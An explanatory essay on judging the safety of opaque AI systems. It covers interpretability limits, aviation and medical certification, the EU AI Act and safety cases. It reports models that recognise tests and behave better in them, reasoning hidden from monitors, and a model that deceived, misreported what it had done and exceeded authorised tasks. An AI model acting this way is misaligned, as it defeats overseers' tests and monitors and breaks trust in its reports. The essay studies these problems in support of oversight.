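This is a serious objection to treating a list of neurons as an explanation. ARC's researchers identified what several of the 16 internal values in their 432-weight network tracked, but still couldn't predict its mistakes. The unexplained part may also be large. If 30% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have no single main meaning, about 92,000 are left unexplained in a model that is small by current standards.

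Partial knowledge of neurons already has some uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also examined "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous facts, and found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Developers often judge unlearning by whether the model can still answer questions about those facts, and a developer who relied only on that test would have thought the model had forgotten them.

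### Models that recognise a test

A tablet has the same chemistry inside a drug trial as outside it, and an engine normally behaves the same on a test bench as on the road, though people can build one that doesn't. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and to control their exhaust fully only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which researchers discovered by measuring the cars' exhaust while driving them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that program deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests and behave better in them without anyone intending it.

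If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, this undermines calculations such as the rule of three. By that rule, 3,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit of about one failure in 1,000 uses. But if the model recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 are evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to about one in 100. If it recognised every test, the results set no limit, however many tests there were. Testers usually don't know what percentage of the tests the model recognised, and they can't rely on a model that conceals its motives to tell them.

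Anthropic faced this problem in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers ran their existing tests before the release, the rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations for a prompt about being in a test with those for a prompt about talking to a real user. The team then steered the model by subtracting the difference while it took the tests again, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

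That figure does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in real use, because steering only partly stopped the model from recognising tests, and changing a model's activations can also cause bad behaviour directly. Google DeepMind says ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty of this work. But the result gave Anthropic a good reason not to trust the 0%, and repeating the same tests could not have provided that reason. The researchers did not need to know how the model recognised a test, and features from a sparse autoencoder worked no better than the difference between the model's activations on two prompts.

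### Reasoning that models do not write down

Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A model that plans to cheat may write down the plan, so another AI system can look for it. By late 2026, developers were reporting that this method had become less dependable. Some of these reports appeared in system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks.

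According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, their activations become more important as evidence.

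Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. Over the past year it has given more attention to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. It monitors activations for signs of misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention. It also investigates why models acted as they did in incidents such as the cyberattacks that Anthropic's models carried out on real systems. The team has moved in much the same direction as Nanda's, despite Amodei's greater optimism in 2025.

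### Testing the tools themselves

Before relying on a tool that reads activations, people need evidence that its readings mean what they seem to mean. Researchers can get some by testing a prediction. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single pattern in its activations, the model should stop refusing harmful requests when they remove that pattern. Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and see whether an investigator finds it. Marks and colleagues used teams of people as investigators, and Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent.

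This kind of evidence has the same limits as other tests. Google DeepMind's researchers imagine a lie detector that responds only when a model's reasoning includes an explicit thought such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on crude lies and miss every subtle one. The problem also arises in practice. In AuditBench, tools that worked well on one kind of planted flaw failed on another. An auditor who reports that a probe found no deception should also report which planted deceptions the probe had caught and which it had missed.

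## What safety rules ask of systems that cannot be read

Regulators have to decide whether to approve systems before researchers agree on how much to trust a probe or a test result. Aviation rules come closest to requiring inspectable steps, while medical regulators give more weight to trials. Regulators in both fields also rely on experienced people to judge whether a new product is similar enough to an old one.

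### Tracing every line of code to a requirement

The main standard for software in airliners is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. American and European regulators accept compliance with it as one way to get software approved.

A manufacturer first works out what could happen if the software failed. If the result could be catastrophic, the software is Level A and has to meet 71 objectives. For 30 of these, someone other than the person who did the work must check it. Software whose failure would be a minor problem is Level D and has 26 objectives, and software that can't affect safety is Level E and has none.

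Engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and their results. They also have to trace every line of code back to a requirement, as *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains. A reviewer can then find unimplemented requirements and code that isn't tied to any requirement.

They also measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Here is a simplified version of the landing rule in the A320 that ran off the runway at Warsaw:

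if there is weight on both legs *or* the wheels are turning fast, allow the spoilers

Three tests are enough:

| Weight on both legs | Wheels turning fast | Spoilers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |

Only the weight changes between the first test and the second, and only the wheels change between the first and the third. If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the last two tests would have failed.

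The correctly typed rule passes all three, but it was still a bad rule for a wet runway. DO-178C leaves that problem to a separate safety analysis of the whole aircraft. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, Holloway identifies the standard's fundamental assumption as the belief that correct software will not make the aircraft unsafe if other engineers have got the requirements right.

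### One test that runs all the code

The code for a neural network is short and simple, because it mostly multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which nobody wrote. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) that engineers therefore can't trace the weights to requirements.

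Measuring code coverage doesn't help much either. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly chosen input ran 100% of a network's code. ARC's 432-weight network also puts every input through the same few operations, so a tester could cover nearly all its code at once and learn almost nothing about why it is wrong one time in twenty.

If a developer treated the weights as a data file, like a navigation database, DO-178C would require the developer to verify all the behaviour the file produces, which isn't possible for a large network.

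Dmitriev and colleagues found a route for Level D. They treat the trained network as a detailed design, which programmers turn into code. At higher levels, engineers would have to check that design and trace it to the requirements, but Level D has no objectives for detailed designs. The developer would still have to write down what the network must do and test whether it does.

This is a reasonable reading of the standard, and it suits functions whose failure would cause only minor problems. But it works because Level D does not require anyone to examine the weights, so it offers no way to approve a network for flight controls.

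A report backed by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". This is more accurate than blaming non-determinism in the systems themselves, as people in the industry sometimes do. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of its working group on AI, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". But a network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input if engineers also fix the order of its arithmetic, and this repeatability does not restore a deterministic link between requirements and implementation.

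### Learning assurance

EASA wants to fill the gap with what it calls learning assurance, which is evidence about how developers chose the data, trained the network and tested the result. It worked on the idea with the company Daedalean, using a network that finds runways in camera images. They recommended three separate sets of checks:

- Developers should know where the data came from, and the data should cover all the conditions in which the aircraft will use the network.
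- Training should be repeatable and should settle on a stable result.
- Engineers should test how well the finished network performs and whether it meets its operating guarantees.

The developer also has to state the conditions in which the system may be used. For a runway detector, these might be daylight and visibility of at least five kilometres. The developer would need images from the full range of these conditions, including awkward combinations such as low sun on a wet runway. The crew would need to know when the aircraft was outside that range.

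In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions for regulators to ask, including how an operator will notice falling performance or a change in the incoming data. The amount of evidence required depends on the risk. If people independently check everything an AI tool produces, its developer may not need to get the tool approved. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and says authorities should ask whether that person's job is realistic when something goes wrong.

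The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the detailed standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes its two stages. Engineers first design and validate the model, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify the result. The second stage draws heavily on DO-178C, because engineers can still check that a computer carries out the network's arithmetic correctly.

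These rules were still unfinished in late 2026. EASA published its first formal proposal in November 2025 and released the last planned version of its technical guidance for comment in June 2026. EUROCAE lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026.

EASA insists that AI must not lower the level of safety people expect. That will be hard to achieve for the most critical functions, because good data and repeatable training don't establish a failure rate, and no practical amount of testing can show that the rate is as low as one in a billion. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found no single method adequate at every level of risk. Formal verification, monitoring during flight and restrictions on the system's design each met only some of the objectives. EASA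 expects the first uses to be modest, such as supporting human decisions.

### Trials and planned updates for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses whether a medical device is safe and effective for a stated use, and does not require the maker to explain a network's weights. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first program allowed to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. The developer tested it in a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, with pass marks set in advance. The program detected 87.2% of patients with the disease, above the 85% pass mark, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, above the 82.5% pass mark.

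For most AI devices, the manufacturer takes an easier route and shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often by testing it on stored scans instead of running a new trial. Approval depends, as in Downer's account of aviation, on someone judging that two designs are alike. Small differences can add up when each new device is compared with the one before it.

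Trial results apply to the version researchers tested and may not hold after an update. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes they expect to make, such as retraining the program on images from another scanner, and it sets out the tests each new version must pass and the risks involved. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

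This is a sensible answer to the difficulty of testing a product that keeps changing, but it covers only changes that someone can describe in advance. Software that reads mammograms still does the same task after it is retrained on new scans, but a new version of a general-purpose language model may be able to do things its developer did not plan.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act also allows opaque models in serious uses. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as programs that sort job applications or assess whether someone can repay a loan.

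Under the transparency requirement, users must be able to interpret such a system's output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state its measured accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, meaning that the system should cope with errors and faults, but sets no figure. A company can therefore comply without being able to explain the weights. People affected by certain decisions have a right to an explanation of the part the system played, but this need not include an account of its computations.

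Technical committees are supposed to define "appropriate" more exactly, but their standards are late, which is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. A system that reaches the market before the relevant date usually comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to keep an old system unchanged, even if a newer one would be safer.

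Separate obligations have applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under a voluntary EU code of practice, developers of the most capable models are asked to explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, which amounts to making a safety case.

### A safety case for an AI agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Holloway lists five components: claims, evidence, arguments connecting the two, the context in which the claims hold, and assumptions. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people.

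In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four ways a developer of advanced AI could argue that a model is safe. The model might be unable to cause a catastrophe, controls around it might be strong enough to prevent one, it might be trustworthy despite its abilities, or credible AI advisers might judge it safe. Inability is the simplest to test, but it becomes harder to argue as models improve. A proof of the kind proposed for guaranteed safe AI would be stronger evidence, but nobody has one for any of today's most capable models.

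Suppose a company wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its software. The main claim is that the agent will not cause serious damage while doing this job over the next six months. The case, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely goes beyond its task | No violations in 3,000 test tasks | The tests may leave out unusual tasks |
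| It behaves the same way at work as in tests | Tests copied from real jobs, and a probe for signs that it recognises a test | **Weak link:** nobody knows how many tests it recognised |
| A monitor catches most violations | It caught 90 of 100 that testers planted | Real violations may be harder to spot |
| A violation that gets past the monitor does little damage | The agent has no internet access, and a person approves each change | People may approve changes without reading them |

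By the rule of three, the 3,000 tests support an upper limit of about one violation in 1,000 tasks. If the monitor misses one violation in ten, about 100 tasks in a million could involve a violation that nobody catches. But if the agent behaved well in 90% of the tests only because it recognised them, that figure could be as high as 1,000.

Even that calculation may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the monitor would catch a real violation as often as a planted one. An agent that can hide its behaviour from testers might also hide it from the monitor, which would make both the test results and the monitor's score less reliable.

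The company could steer the agent so that it is less likely to recognise a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and then repeat the tests. If violations appeared, the 3,000 clean results would be much weaker evidence. If none appeared, the company would have more reason to trust those results, though the steering may not have worked completely.

The limits on what the agent can do depend least on its honesty, so a cautious company would put much of its effort into them, for example by giving the agent a copy of the code and no passwords. The case also covers only this job. If the company later wanted the agent to answer customers' emails, it would need new evidence and probably different limits.

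### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in tests of this kind of behaviour. The company had planned to release it in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

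The model had improved in other ways, and was less likely to stop before finishing a job, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to train an agent both to persist through obstacles and to stay within its permitted scope. OpenAI did not yet know what had caused the worse behaviour and planned to investigate.

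The company did not need an explanation to justify holding the model back. Misbehaviour in tests is good evidence of a problem, whereas good behaviour may only mean that the model recognised the tests. Contrived tests can make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use, but a mistake of that kind would only have delayed the product.

Behavioural evidence is a weaker reason to release the next version. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI intended to keep refining the model. A developer that retrains a model until it passes the tests an earlier one failed may have corrected the fault or may only have taught the model to pass. Finding the cause of the original failure would help the developer tell which.

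Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original report of the decision to hold it back did not name them. Without knowing the tests and the pass marks, nobody outside the company can tell how strict the decision was or whether another model with the same scores would also have been held back.

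### Does following a standard make software safe?

A manufacturer can meet every objective of a standard and still build something dangerous. Graydon and Holloway argue in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work. They point out that no objective in DO-178C requires engineers to directly measure the software's effect on safety, or even its correctness. Engineers have to show, for example, that they reviewed the requirements and tested enough of the code.

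Supporters of DO-178C point to aviation's safety record. Holloway wrote around 2013 that no fatal airline accident had been blamed on a software error. But this doesn't show that the standard made the software safe, since careful companies might have built safe software without it. The 737 MAX crashes have also complicated Holloway's claim, because the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down was following its requirements.

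Graydon and Holloway give several reasons a standard might help even without direct measurements. Each check may catch mistakes that others miss, and regulators can refuse approval until a company improves its design. The standard may also keep incompetent developers out of the business. Holloway's classification of the 71 Level A objectives supports a modest version of this defence. He expected 21 to serve directly in an argument that the software is correct, 36 to increase confidence in that argument, and 14 to provide context.

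The objection is more serious for learning assurance, which has no long safety record. Regulators could test learning assurance by giving teams networks with planted faults, such as a runway detector trained on too few pictures of snow, and seeing whether the required checks reveal them. This would be better evidence than a list of completed checks, though it would not show how often real faults get through.

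### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can also become an argument for a decision already made. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before but missed the danger that killed the crew. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. They had treated the safety case largely as paperwork and left about 40% of the hazards they had identified unresolved.

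The Nimrod's long service record was real evidence of safety, but it led people to stop looking for contrary evidence. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" to encourage people to look for dangers. An AI developer with a release date has a similar incentive to find reasons to go ahead. It can reduce this bias by setting pass marks before it sees the results, and by paying independent reviewers to look for flaws in its safety case and publish what they find.

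Putting a number on confidence in the whole case is not a reliable safeguard. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for doing this and found that small changes to the inventors' own examples could make every one give implausible results (described in Rushby 2017). Rushby argues that this happens because the methods treat a case as a collection of evidence and ignore the logic connecting it. For the coding agent, they might count the test results and the monitor's score as two separate reasons for confidence, though both depend on the agent not hiding its behaviour.

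### Kroll's record of choices

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll thinks policymakers have concentrated too much on how opaque programs compute their answers. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), he argues that somebody always decides a system is fit for its purpose, and that the public can demand the reasons. He thinks rules should require developers to record their assumptions, their choices and how they decided the system was good enough, rather than explain each behaviour. The record would show who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why.

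One of Kroll's examples is a program that learns to judge loan applicants partly by the quality of their clothes, because well-dressed people tend to have higher incomes. The program could output an accurate explanation of each decision and still be a bad way to choose borrowers, since nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and an applicant can borrow a suit. A reviewer who asked why the developer considered clothing a suitable measure could reject the program before anyone used it. Kroll adds that a plausible explanation for a wrong answer can do harm, because people tend to trust computers.

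Kroll goes too far in claiming that no system is wholly inscrutable. Nobody could work out from a complete record of how and why ARC trained its 432-weight network which sequences of numbers the network will get wrong. A company that releases a general-purpose model also can't record a judgement about every use, because it doesn't know what those uses will be. Kroll partly allows for this by asking developers to keep measuring how a system behaves in the real world and what effects it has.

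But the record would be useful even where nobody can explain the model. For a decision like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra, it would include the pass mark for each test, the date the company set it, and the name of anyone who could overrule it. Outsiders could then check whether the company changed its pass marks after seeing the results.
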